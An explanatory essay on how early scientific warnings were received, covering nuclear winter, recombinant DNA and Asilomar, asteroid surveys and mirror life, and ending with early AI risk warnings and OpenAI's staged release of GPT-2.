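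Sagan (1983) wrote *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, published in *Foreign Affairs* that winter, while the *Science* paper was still in press. He called it "apparently inescapable" that governments must cut their arsenals, as fast as possible, below the level that could cause a climatic catastrophe. He put that threshold at 500 to 2,000 warheads, when the two superpowers had close to 50,000 nuclear weapons. The article opens by saying that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than other claims. But Sagan relied on a new and very simple model to set the threshold, which would have required governments to give up at least 96 per cent of their weapons.

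### Milder cooling

Atmospheric scientists criticised TTAPS for modelling only a single column of air, neglecting feedbacks and treating the removal of smoke by rain too crudely. They had better models within a year or two. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, published the best-known reappraisal in *Foreign Affairs* in 1986. In their three-dimensional model, winds brought ocean warmth over the continents and rain washed out much of the smoke. They found cooling more like the onset of autumn than the depth of winter, and wrote that the global apocalypse predicted by the first studies now had "a vanishingly low level of probability".

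Neither man worked for a weapons laboratory, and they used the same physics as TTAPS, so their paper was an ordinary scientific correction. Autumn temperatures in July would still ruin many harvests, and the two men did not say that the danger had gone.

In 1990 Turco, Toon and their three original co-authors reviewed the evidence again in *Climate and Smoke*. They described their earlier figures, which included an average cooling of up to 25°C over land, as first-order estimates. Other models of the early 1990s, with longer simulations and oceans that interacted with the air, gave average coolings of 10 to 20°C over land. By then eleven comprehensive studies had come from the United States, the Soviet Union, West Germany and Australia. Their results varied partly because they started with different wars and amounts of smoke, but most found significant effects around the world.

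### Attacks on motives

Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped to design the hydrogen bomb and to found the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, called Sagan a "propagandizer". Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that Teller argued that nobody knew enough to say whether the climate would cool, and did not deny that it might. Ross also notes that Livermore stood to gain from the arms build-up that Sagan opposed. Sagan had tried to involve such critics, and in his *Foreign Affairs* article he thanked Teller among those who had discussed or reviewed a draft.

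Livermore scientists had privately reached similar results. A 1983 internal study, described by Portside (2024), found that a full-scale war could cut sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere by 90 per cent or more and cool the continents by up to 30°C. The laboratory's public doubts were therefore probably not purely technical.

Officials on every side used the theory to support what they already wanted. The Soviet government said the theory was proven and cited it against American plans for limited nuclear war, but an American expert on Soviet policy told Congress that Moscow had changed neither its strategy nor its civil defence because of it. President Reagan used the theory to justify his proposed missile shield. Defense Secretary Weinberger (1985) told Congress in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* that the possibility of nuclear winter only strengthened the need to prevent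 nuclear war, which in his view meant keeping up deterrence. Ossoff (2016) adds that some analysts took the theory as an argument for smaller weapons, which would do less damage to the climate.

Sagan's opponents were right that he had wanted deep cuts in nuclear arms before he saw these results. That gave them reason to check his numbers carefully, as other scientists were already doing, but it did not make the numbers wrong.

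### The Kuwait oil fires

In January 1991, as the Gulf War began, Sagan warned that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. Iraqi troops lit more than 600 wells, and crews capped the last one in November. In places the smoke made noon as dark as night, and temperatures around the Gulf fell by several degrees. But Asia's harvests were spared. Research aircraft found that most of the smoke stayed in the lower atmosphere, where clouds and rain removed it.

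In *The Demon-Haunted World*, Sagan later listed this forecast among his mistakes and admitted that he had not stressed the uncertainty enough. The fires were a poor test of nuclear winter, because hundreds of separate wells in a desert do not merge into a firestorm. They did show that a huge quantity of black smoke will not necessarily rise into the stratosphere on its own. Intense forest fires have since shown that some smoke can get there. But Sagan had treated Kuwait as a small version of his theory, which gave the public reason to treat it as a refutation.

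### Crichton's lecture

In January 2003, two months after his novel *Prey* came out, Michael Crichton gave a lecture titled "Aliens Cause Global Warming" at the California Institute of Technology. He used nuclear winter as an example of politicised science. He complained that nobody could know the values that went into the calculation, and that the publicity had come before the papers, which he said was a way to sell products, not to do science. He thought scientists with doubts had kept quiet because they did not want to seem in favour of nuclear war. He then turned to his main target, the scientific consensus on climate change.

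Crichton was right about the order of events and the uncertainty. But scientists can handle uncertain inputs by running a calculation with a range of values, as the TTAPS group had done. Scientists had also spoken up within three years of the announcement, when Thompson and Schneider published their reappraisal. Like the critics who cited the year 2000 problem, Crichton used an old warning against a newer one that rested on separate evidence.

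### Why the research stopped

Badash's *A Nuclear Winter's Tale*, the main history of the episode, traces the subject's rise and fall through the research, publicity and politics of the Reagan years. Scouras and colleagues found that publications peaked soon after 1983, fell to one or two a year by 1987, and essentially ceased from 1994 to 2006. The numbers are small because they counted only studies that covered every step from smoke to climate, plus selected policy papers.

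The fall by 1987 came before the Cold War ended, but this is weak evidence that the backlash caused it, because relations between Washington and Moscow were already improving and the large official assessments were finished. The American government also kept funding research on the subject, which suggests that ridicule did not drive funders away. The National Security Archive (2022) has published an interagency study from 1988 that projected severe disruption of food supplies. The Department of Energy, which runs the weapons laboratories, was still paying for climate modelling in the early 1990s. Even a hostile writer for the Independent Institute, an American think tank, acknowledges that the Defense Department took the theory seriously and spent millions of dollars on studies.

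After 1991 people lost interest in all nuclear dangers, including those that nobody had ridiculed. This is the best evidence that the end of the Cold War was the main cause of the damage to nuclear winter research. Scouras and colleagues agree, but they also blame the mixing of science with politics, as well as policy proposals that governments found impractical.

The end of the Cold War is a weaker explanation for why the subject took so long to come back. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the United States and Russia still had thousands of warheads. When research resumed, Congress held no hearings on it, and much of the later money came from private foundations, disarmament groups and the Swiss foreign ministry. The old quarrel may have made American officials wary, but they may equally have disliked being told again to give up their weapons. No funder seems to have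 said openly that it avoided nuclear winter because of the subject's reputation, so the effect of the backlash in these years remains a guess.

### The return of the theory

In 2007 Alan Robock, Toon and their colleagues returned to the question with modern climate models. They first simulated a much smaller war, in which India and Pakistan exploded 100 bombs about the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima. They estimated that five million tonnes of soot would reach the upper atmosphere, which is only a hundredth of a gram per square metre if spread evenly over the Earth. In their model, this soot cooled the planet by about 1.25°C for years and cut rainfall by a tenth. They also simulated the old superpower war again, with 150 million tonnes of soot. Temperatures fell by seven to eight degrees and were still four degrees down a decade later. The simple model of 1983 had overestimated the cooling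 but greatly underestimated how long it would last.

Lili Xia and her colleagues extended the calculation to food supplies in a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*. They estimated that about 5.3 billion people would not have enough to eat after a worst-case war between the United States and Russia, according to SDP Noticias' *El devastador número de muertes que provocaría una guerra nuclear mundial*. The figure assumes that countries stop trading food. Governments could save many of those people by continuing to trade or growing hardier crops, but nobody could count on that after such a war.

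All these results depend on the soot rising high enough. The 2007 study assumed that each bomb would burn 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima. A hundred bombs would then burn 1,300 square kilometres. To produce five million tonnes of soot, that area would have to yield nearly four kilograms per square metre, which is possible only in places with a great deal to burn.

In 2018 Jon Reisner and his colleagues at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, simulated the fire itself. They used the same war scenario and climate model as an earlier university study, which had found a cooling of up to 1.6°C. In their simulations much less soot reached the stratosphere, and none produced a nuclear winter. Robock, Toon and a colleague replied that the simulated fire was not typical of a dense South Asian city. They thought Reisner's group had assumed too little fuel and that a real attack would start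 firestorms.

Livermore scientists then published their own simulation in 2020. They found more cooling than Los Alamos had, but the cooling ended sooner than the university group had predicted. Ross argues that the dispute has always divided civilian scientists from weapons laboratories. He is right about much of the rhetoric, but the Livermore results of 1983 and 2020 do not fit his pattern well.

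### The state of the science in 2026

The National Academies published their review in June 2025, forty years after their last comprehensive study. The committee did no modelling of its own. It proposed four standard war scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and noted that many earlier studies had used far larger exchanges than today's stockpiles allow. Most published studies find that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the whole planet. The committee found that the greatest physical uncertainties were how much fuel modern cities contain, how it burns once buildings have collapsed, and how high the smoke rises. It asked American agencies to have several groups run the same cases to find out why their results differ.

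New studies do not always address that uncertainty. In April 2026 researchers at the University of Exeter modelled a small nuclear war on the border between Russia and Ukraine. Piacente (2026) reported in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar* that they found the Northern Hemisphere would cool by about 1°C in the first year, with falls of up to 5°C in parts of Russia and 4°C in parts of the United States, and that the disruption would last about six years. But they began by assuming that five million tonnes of soot were already in the stratosphere, so their result shows what would happen if Robock is right about the fires but does not test whether he is.

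The United Nations is preparing its first study of the subject since 1988. In December 2024 the General Assembly set up an independent panel to examine the effects of nuclear war on climate, health, farming and economies over periods from days to decades (UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*). China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote in favour, and the United States abstained. One of the 21 members is Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos (New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact*). Ross criticises him for treating milder estimates as the more objective ones. Dubey's presence may make the report harder to dismiss as the work of one camp. The panel consulted governments and outside experts in New York in April 2026 and had a session scheduled in Geneva in September. It is due to report in 2027, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists'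 *Nuclear winter why study it now* (2026).

Researchers who find something alarming in an AI system may want to announce it together with a demand, such as a halt to training above a certain size. Sagan's experience suggests that they should show their method to sceptics first, and publish it no later than the press release. They can still argue for a policy. Sagan's critics would probably have questioned his motives even if he had not done so, since everyone could see what nuclear winter implied for the arms race. But he tied his demand to a threshold from a first, simple model, so every correction to the model looked like a defeat for the policy. AI researchers would do better to ask first for steps that would make sense even if the danger were a third as large, such as paying a rival group to repeat the experiment, and to say which results would justify asking for more. They should also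 be careful about offering the next incident as a test of their theory, as Sagan did with Kuwait, unless it closely resembles the danger they have in mind.

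## Early warnings that did not discredit their fields

In July 1974 eleven American molecular biologists asked their colleagues to join them in putting off two kinds of experiment, a much smaller request than Sagan's call for governments to give up nearly all their nuclear weapons. Molecular biology went on to flourish. Astronomers who warned about asteroids also kept their standing, even after a false alarm in 1998 made headlines around the world. The biologists who warned in 2024 about "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, have kept their standing so far.

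### The Berg letter

By 1974 biologists could cut DNA from two organisms with enzymes, join the pieces and put the result into a bacterium, which copied it as it multiplied. They mostly used *Escherichia coli*, which exchanges genes with other bacteria and has strains that live in the human gut. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), a letter to *Science*, warned that new combinations of genes might therefore spread among people, animals and plants, with unpredictable effects.

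The signatories asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The pause would also cover experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked the US National Institutes of Health to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting of scientists early the next year. The signatories had almost no data. They wrote that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the pause would delay or end some worthwhile research.

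Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that the pause was "universally observed". Time's *Doomsday* compares the pause to a 1939 appeal by a handful of physicists, who asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use. That appeal failed at first because a group in Paris kept publishing.

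The biologists had several advantages over the physicists. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the technique, both signed the letter, so nobody could call the signatories outsiders. They were giving up experiments of their own and had specified which ones. Because a meeting was due within months, scientists who complied did not expect to lose years of work.

### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

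About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with lawyers and reporters present. The scientists agreed almost unanimously that every experiment needed containment. The organisers' report, *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), allowed most of the work to resume, with stricter precautions for experiments judged more hazardous.

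The NIH turned this principle into guidelines in June 1976. Physical containment had four levels, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed building with airlocks and filtered air. Biological containment had three levels, and the higher ones required bacteria weakened so that they would die outside the laboratory. Stronger containment of one kind could allow weaker containment of the other. For random pieces of primate DNA, which might contain a virus able to infect people, the guidelines required either the strictest laboratory with moderately weakened bacteria or the next strictest with the most weakened bacteria. The guidelines prohibited a few experiments, such as copying the genes for the most powerful toxins.

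NIH researchers then tested the danger by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them. The mice caught the virus far less easily this way than from the virus itself. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most routine experiments needed no special approval. In 1982, American companies began selling human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

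The biologists, unlike the engineers who prepared for the year 2000, could find out whether they had been too cautious, and officials could relax the guidelines one level at a time. The guidelines bound only scientists who took federal money, but companies mostly followed them voluntarily.

### Second thoughts and missing subjects

Several participants came to think they had overstated the danger. James Watson, who had signed the letter, soon called the pause a mistake. Cohen complained that people had mistaken a precaution for proof of a hazard. They had some reason for regret, since they had faced the temporary ban in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and more than a dozen bills in Congress to control the research. None of the bills became law, partly because scientists lobbied against them and could point to existing guidelines.

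The other main criticism is that the organisers left too much out. They kept biological weapons and human genetic modification off the programme, so participants discussed little except laboratory safety, on which biologists were the natural experts. Critics say this let scientists regulate themselves and kept the public away from the larger questions. *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopaedia entry, notes that the meeting's wider legacy remains controversial.

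The Asilomar conference did not address the ethics of altering human beings or the use of the new genetic methods in weapons. The organisers could hardly have settled the ethics in three and a half days, and trying might have prevented agreement on laboratory safety. Leaving out weapons looks worse in hindsight, because the Soviet Union had just begun a large secret programme to develop biological weapons with these methods. The programme continued for more than fifteen years, although the treaty banning such weapons came into force a month after the conference. A meeting of biologists would probably not have stopped it. The conference is therefore a good precedent for controlling accidents among scientists who want to cooperate, but not for controlling people who mean harm.

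### Counting asteroids

Few people in the 1980s took asteroid impacts seriously enough to fear them. Astronomers seeking money to search for dangerous asteroids complained of a "giggle factor": officials laughed at the subject because it sounded like a film plot and nobody could point to a city that an asteroid had destroyed. The ridicule lessened as evidence grew that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. In March 1989 an asteroid several hundred metres across passed within about 700,000 kilometres of Earth, and astronomers noticed it only afterwards. Congress then asked NASA for a study.

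The result was a workshop report, NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey*, edited by David Morrison and issued in January 1992. Arthur C. Clarke had invented the name "Spaceguard" for a similar project in a science fiction novel, which probably made the report easier to ridicule. *The Spaceguard Survey* estimated, to within a factor of two, that about 2,000 asteroids wider than a kilometre crossed the Earth's orbit, and that astronomers had found fewer than a tenth of them. It concentrated on asteroids of this size because the impact of one could damage harvests all over the world.

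Astronomers often multiplied the low odds of an impact by its enormous death toll, because the two are hard to think about together. If an impact large enough to kill a quarter of humanity happens once in 500,000 years, a person's chance of dying in one in any given year is 1/500,000 × 1/4, or one in two million. Over a 75-year life, that comes to about one in 27,000, which is small but in the range of risks that governments already spend money to reduce.

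The contributors asked for a network of telescopes, called Spaceguard, to find as many as a thousand near-Earth asteroids a month instead of a few. It was to complete a census of nearly all the large ones in about 25 years. At the rate of the time, the same census would have taken centuries. A later National Academies report put it at about 9 per cent complete and said that astronomers were finding only about 1 per cent of the remaining objects each year, so reaching 90 per cent would have taken some 220 years. Most asteroids on a dangerous path would pass the Earth many times before hitting it, so the survey would usually give decades of notice, though much less for comets from the outer solar system.

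The search did not depend on any decision about weapons, although weapons came up almost at once. At a companion workshop that January, scientists from the weapons laboratories, including Edward Teller, discussed using nuclear explosives to deflect asteroids. Sagan later objected that anyone who could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. If astronomers had tied their telescopes to a plan for nuclear weapons in space, everyone who opposed the weapons would have opposed the telescopes too.

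In July 1994 fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark marks that amateurs could see through small telescopes. Some of the marks were larger than the Earth. Congress later directed NASA to find 90 per cent of kilometre-sized near-Earth objects by 2008, and the agency was close to that goal by 2009, according to the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010).

### The false alarm of 1998

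On 11 March 1998 Brian Marsden, who ran the international clearing house for asteroid observations, announced that the asteroid 1997 XF11 would pass very close to the Earth in October 2028. His best estimate was about 50,000 kilometres, and he said a collision was not entirely out of the question. Newspapers and television stations around the world reported it. The next day astronomers in California found the asteroid in photographs from 1990. They now had eight years of positions instead of three months, and calculated that it would miss by about 950,000 kilometres. Other specialists argued that Marsden's original data, properly analysed, had already ruled out a collision in 2028.

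Some of Marsden's colleagues were furious, and they changed how they announced results. NASA asked the astronomers it funded to check alarming results with one another before telling the public, and the International Astronomical Union offered to review such results within 72 hours. In 1999 astronomers meeting in Turin adopted the Torino scale, devised by Richard Binzel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of a collision with the energy it would release. Zero means that the chance is effectively nil or the object is too small to matter, while 8 to 10 mean that a collision is certain, with effects ranging from local destruction to a global catastrophe.

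This system was tested publicly in 2025. Astronomers had discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid roughly 60 metres across that could devastate a city, in late December 2024. By the end of January they gave it more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. That put it at level 3 and required a formal warning under rules they had agreed years before. On 18 February NASA put the chance at 3.1 per cent, the highest it had ever given for an object of that size or larger. Within a week the estimate had fallen below one in 10,000.

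The estimated odds of an asteroid impact often rise before they fall to zero. Astronomers first know only that the asteroid will cross the Earth's path somewhere along a line. If the Earth, which is 12,750 kilometres wide, lies on a line 1.6 million kilometres long, and the asteroid is equally likely to cross at any point, the chance of a hit is about 0.8 per cent. If better observations halve the line and the Earth is still on it, the chance doubles to 1.6 per cent, and another halving makes it 3.2 per cent. The next observations will most likely show that the Earth is off the line, and the chance then drops to zero. The official description of level 3 on the Torino scale therefore states that new observations will most likely move the object to level 0.

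Neither alarm seems to have damaged the field. NASA opened an office for near-Earth objects within months of the 1998 mistake, and in 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid to show that it could change the asteroid's orbit. This evidence is indirect, since funding may have grown for other reasons and does not measure public opinion of astronomers. But there are good reasons to expect little harm. Astronomers had raised the first alarm themselves, and they announced the correction within a day. Nobody had evacuated a city or paid for repairs, so nobody felt cheated. In 2025 the public also heard a probability from the start, and a forecast that gives a 97 per cent chance of a miss isn't wrong when the asteroid misses. In the road-salting experiment on false alarms, people made better decisions when they saw a probability.

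Astronomers can also settle almost any alarm by looking again, usually within weeks, which most people who warn of catastrophe cannot do. Sagan had no such check for nuclear winter, and the Kuwait fires were a poor test of it.

### The warning about mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves. Life uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids, the units of proteins, and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Nobody has made one, and chemists can so far make only some of the parts.

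In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should make mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror-image molecules. The short article, published in *Science*, summarised a 299-page technical report. Its main argument is that organisms recognise one another largely by molecular shape, so the viruses that kill bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many predators might fail to recognise or digest it. The immune systems of people, other animals and plants might hardly react to it, and most antibiotics would probably not work. It would have less to eat, because most nutrients have the wrong handedness, but a few have no handedness. If it could survive outside the laboratory, it might cause lethal infections in many species, and nobody would know how to remove it.

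They recommended that nobody be allowed to do research aimed at making mirror bacteria, that funders refuse to pay for it, and that governments consider controls on some of the technologies that would make it possible. They did not object to individual mirror-image molecules, which last longer in the body and are already used as drugs. Two of the signatories wrote in Think Global Health that mirror bacteria might be possible in 10 to 30 years.

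Some of the 38 signatories had wanted to build the mirror cells they were warning about. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, they include recipients of a three-million-dollar grant that the US National Science Foundation awarded in 2019 for work on synthetic mirror cells. The concern also came from outside the field. Ornes's *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* traces it to someone at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker behind Muehlhauser's survey. In 2019 Open Philanthropy began to fund Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who then looked into the question. Funding from a group with an interest in catastrophes does not explain why biochemists with grants and reputations in the subject gave up their own goal.

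### Objections and early limits

Critics disagree with the 38 scientists who warned about mirror life over how close it is and how dangerous it would be. Zhu (2025), a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* that mirror organisms were far beyond present science. His group took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. It has been trying since 2016 to make a simplified mirror ribosome and is still years from success. A bacterium needs hundreds or thousands of different components, many of which are not proteins. At the time, nobody could assemble a self-copying cell from ordinary parts. Zhu proposed treating the first such cell as a checkpoint, after which governments would still have time to write rules.

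Other critics doubt the danger itself. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, says in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror organisms would compete very poorly with natural ones. A sceptic's slides, posted by the National Academies, give some evidence for this. When researchers fed an ordinary soil bacterium mirror-image sugar and amino acids, which by symmetry is like feeding a mirror bacterium ordinary food, it grew very badly. The slides also mention single-celled predators that filter food from water regardless of its shape, and natural antibiotics that work by electric charge rather than handedness. The speaker concludes that the risk is probably much lower than the 38 have argued, but calls the soil bacterium an extreme example. Slow growth is also only partly reassuring, because a slow-growing bacterium can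 still spread if little kills it.

Some critics have research or companies to protect. Zhu declared competing interests, and Sven Klussmann, who told reporters that "we should not restrict research too early" (Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*), is a pharmaceutical founder. But their technical points don't depend on those interests, and others can test many of them without building a mirror organism. Zhu also accepts that a ban on creating dangerous organisms of either handedness should be uncontroversial, and mainly objects to limits on the basic research that comes long before their creation.

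The two sides therefore differ most over when to act. In a 2026 report, RAND, an American research institute, rejected waiting for a checkpoint. It reasoned that there may be few reliable signs that anyone is close to creating mirror life, and that by the time the first organism exists it may be too late to contain it, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. John Evans and four colleagues suggested a middle course, with reviews at several points before the research went further (Issues in Science and Technology's *How to Safely Study “Mirror Life”* (2025)).

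Zhu's checkpoint may arrive sooner than he expected. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, made from non-living components, that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* says the cell is neither mirror life nor truly alive. The result still shows how quickly a goal that looks distant can come closer, which is a reason to choose the checkpoints before anyone is near them.

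### Mirror life in late 2026

Scientists discussed the warning at a series of meetings in 2025. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* lists gatherings at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the American national academies. It also lists an appeal against mirror life that participants signed at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar. Several American funders said they would not pay for work aimed at creating mirror life. The academies held their workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that works on the risk (National Academies). This gives some support to the complaint on the sceptic's slides that a fairly small group had driven the discussion.

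Official bodies followed in 2026. In March, the UN Scientific Advisory Board advised countries to establish international safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium. On 20 July, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms.

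That prohibition is a one-line footnote in a policy about making existing germs more dangerous. The footnote does not mention mirror ribosomes or any other intermediate step, and scientists disagree about those steps. The policy also does not restrict most purely computational research, and officials acknowledge that they would need further legal action to stop privately funded work. The 1976 guidelines had the same limit, but most of the relevant scientists then depended on the NIH. No binding global ban exists, and scientists still had not agreed on a line between useful chemistry and dangerous biology after a meeting in Singapore on 28 and 29 September.

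It is too early to call this a success. Nobody knows whether the 38 are right about the danger, and nobody has yet had to give up much, because a mirror bacterium has no obvious use and is many years away. Restraint will become harder if a company can make a valuable drug with a mirror ribosome, since building the ribosome would also be a step towards the bacterium. No popular work like the novel *Prey* has yet brought mirror life to a wide audience. The public has hardly been involved, and Parker, Crawford and colleagues reported in July 2026, in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, that few people outside specialist circles had heard of the subject.

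### What the cases have in common

In all three cases the people who gave the warning worked in or near the field and asked for something specific. This probably helped, but it cannot be enough on its own, because the nuclear winter group had both expertise and a numerical threshold. The more telling difference is who would have had to give something up, and how much. Berg and his colleagues asked biologists to give up a few experiments for several months. The astronomers wanted a modest sum for telescopes, which threatened nobody's job. Sagan's proposal would have required two governments to give up most of their nuclear arsenals. In the mirror life dispute, much of the resistance comes from scientists who fear for their current research, and it might fade if the limits clearly spared that research.

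The warnings varied much more in technical preparation. The mirror life group spent years on its analysis and published 299 pages, but the Berg letter was about one page long and did not estimate the risk. A warning can also be wrong without discrediting its field. The hazards of recombinant DNA turned out to be small, and XF11 was never going to hit the Earth in 2028. It seems to matter more that scientists can find an error soon and correct it themselves.

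Three cases cannot prove this, especially since one is unfinished and all three were chosen because their fields did well. The fields might have prospered anyway. Genetic engineering was expected to produce insulin and large profits, which would have attracted money after almost any early dispute, while molecular manufacturing had no products to sell.

AI risk advocates could most easily copy the precision of the Berg letter. An AI laboratory that worries about a kind of training could name it, stop doing it first, and say when outside experts will review the pause and what evidence would end it. Several laboratories could agree in advance on a public scale that scores dangerous incidents by likelihood and severity, and say plainly that most early alerts will come to nothing. Laboratories will find restraint harder than the biologists did, since a company that pauses may lose customers to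 one that doesn't. They should also put military and criminal uses on the agenda from the start, even if that slows agreement, because rules that cover only accidents would leave those dangers unaddressed, as Asilomar did with biological weapons.

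## Early warnings about advanced AI and how they were received

Some of the biologists who signed the Berg letter had invented the technique they warned about. The best-known people who warned about AI in early 2015, such as the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, did not build AI systems, and researchers who built such systems found their warnings easy to dismiss. By September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were themselves calling for slower AI development.

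### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In a February 2015 interview, republished by Splinter as *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He argued that people might settle there in a few centuries, and the settlements might become crowded and polluted, but nobody could do anything useful about it yet.

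Ng thought the danger was remote for a technical reason. Translation programs had processed nearly every text that existed in both English and Chinese, yet they translated much worse than people who had read a tiny fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need very different algorithms, and that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. He was right that people learn from much less text, but machine translation improved greatly over the next few years without matching that efficiency, so his example was a poor guide to how fast machines would become capable.

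He repeated the comparison at a San Francisco conference in March 2016, the day after a Google program won a game of Go against one of the world's best players. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that he did not object to committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one.

Ng's response was milder than the chemists' boundary work against Drexler, because he called the danger remote, not impossible, and left others free to study it. He had a commercial interest in AI but did not claim that it was harmless. He expected it to replace jobs within a couple of years and suggested paying people to study. He said that hype about evil AI was whitewashing the more serious problem of job losses (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017).

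Other leading researchers took the risks more seriously. Demis Hassabis, a founder of the British laboratory DeepMind, had made an ethics board a condition of its sale to Google. People who feared AI therefore had a sympathiser running a leading laboratory from early on.

### The staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced a text generator called GPT-2. Its researchers had trained the program to predict the next word in eight million web pages, chosen from links that users of the discussion site Reddit had approved. The program wrote by repeatedly predicting the next word and adding it to the text. Given an opening on a familiar subject, it produced a reasonable passage about half the time. It could also repeat itself, change the subject abruptly or describe fires burning under water.

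The full version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI withheld these numbers (the model's "weights"), the training data and the training code, but published a research paper and a version about 8 per cent of the size. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use such programs to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", including fake news articles, impersonation and spam. It called the decision an experiment that might be wrong and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. OpenAI hoped that holding the model back would give the field more time to discuss when to publish such research.

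Few of these qualifications reached the headlines. *Wired* described a text generator "too dangerous to make public", and *The Guardian* told readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton collected these examples in a post that Zeus News reprints. He thought the model was good work but "science-as-usual", and that any of dozens of laboratories might have produced it within a month or two. In 2015 he had trained networks to fake product reviews, and he agreed that such programs posed some risk, but he could not see what OpenAI achieved by withholding this one.

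Other critics suspected a publicity stunt. According to VentureBeat, François Chollet, creator of a popular AI programming library, and others accused OpenAI of fear-mongering. Another researcher complained that journalists had received early access to the results while no researcher he knew had seen the large model. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news and asked whether people should stop making babies. The Next Web reprinted both remarks and mocked the affair as the Cuban Missile Crisis of harmful AI.

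Reactions to OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement depended partly on people's profession. Howard (2019) reported the next day, in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, that academics researching language processing were mostly hostile. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found that people in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to develop publication rules, even if this model was not especially risky. Policy specialists lost nothing if OpenAI kept the model private, but researchers could not check or build on the results.

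The Gradient published serious arguments for and against releasing OpenAI's full language model. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* predicted that people would become sceptical of generated text, as they had of edited photographs. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Scepticism protects people from forged articles, but it also makes them doubt true ones.

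OpenAI deserved some of the criticism. Its representatives later explained that they had been worried about text generators in general and had not known whether this one was dangerous. But OpenAI had told journalists about a new model and discussed the ethics of releasing models in the same message, so readers could easily conclude that it had built something terrifying.

### What OpenAI found at full release

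OpenAI released a version about a quarter of the full size in May 2019, one about half the size in August, and the full model in November. It also shared larger versions with outside researchers before releasing them to the public. Meanwhile, several people reproduced all or part of the work. One of them, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers.

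OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of generated text out of 10. The quarter-size model scored 6.07, the half-size model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Because the full model scored only slightly higher than the half-size one, OpenAI was more inclined to release it. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute had tested the program with four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and shown that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda, but it had not found them doing so.

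OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's output, a rate the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. If one article in a hundred were machine-written and the detector also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of human writing, then among 10,000 articles it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so about five in six flagged articles would be human-written.

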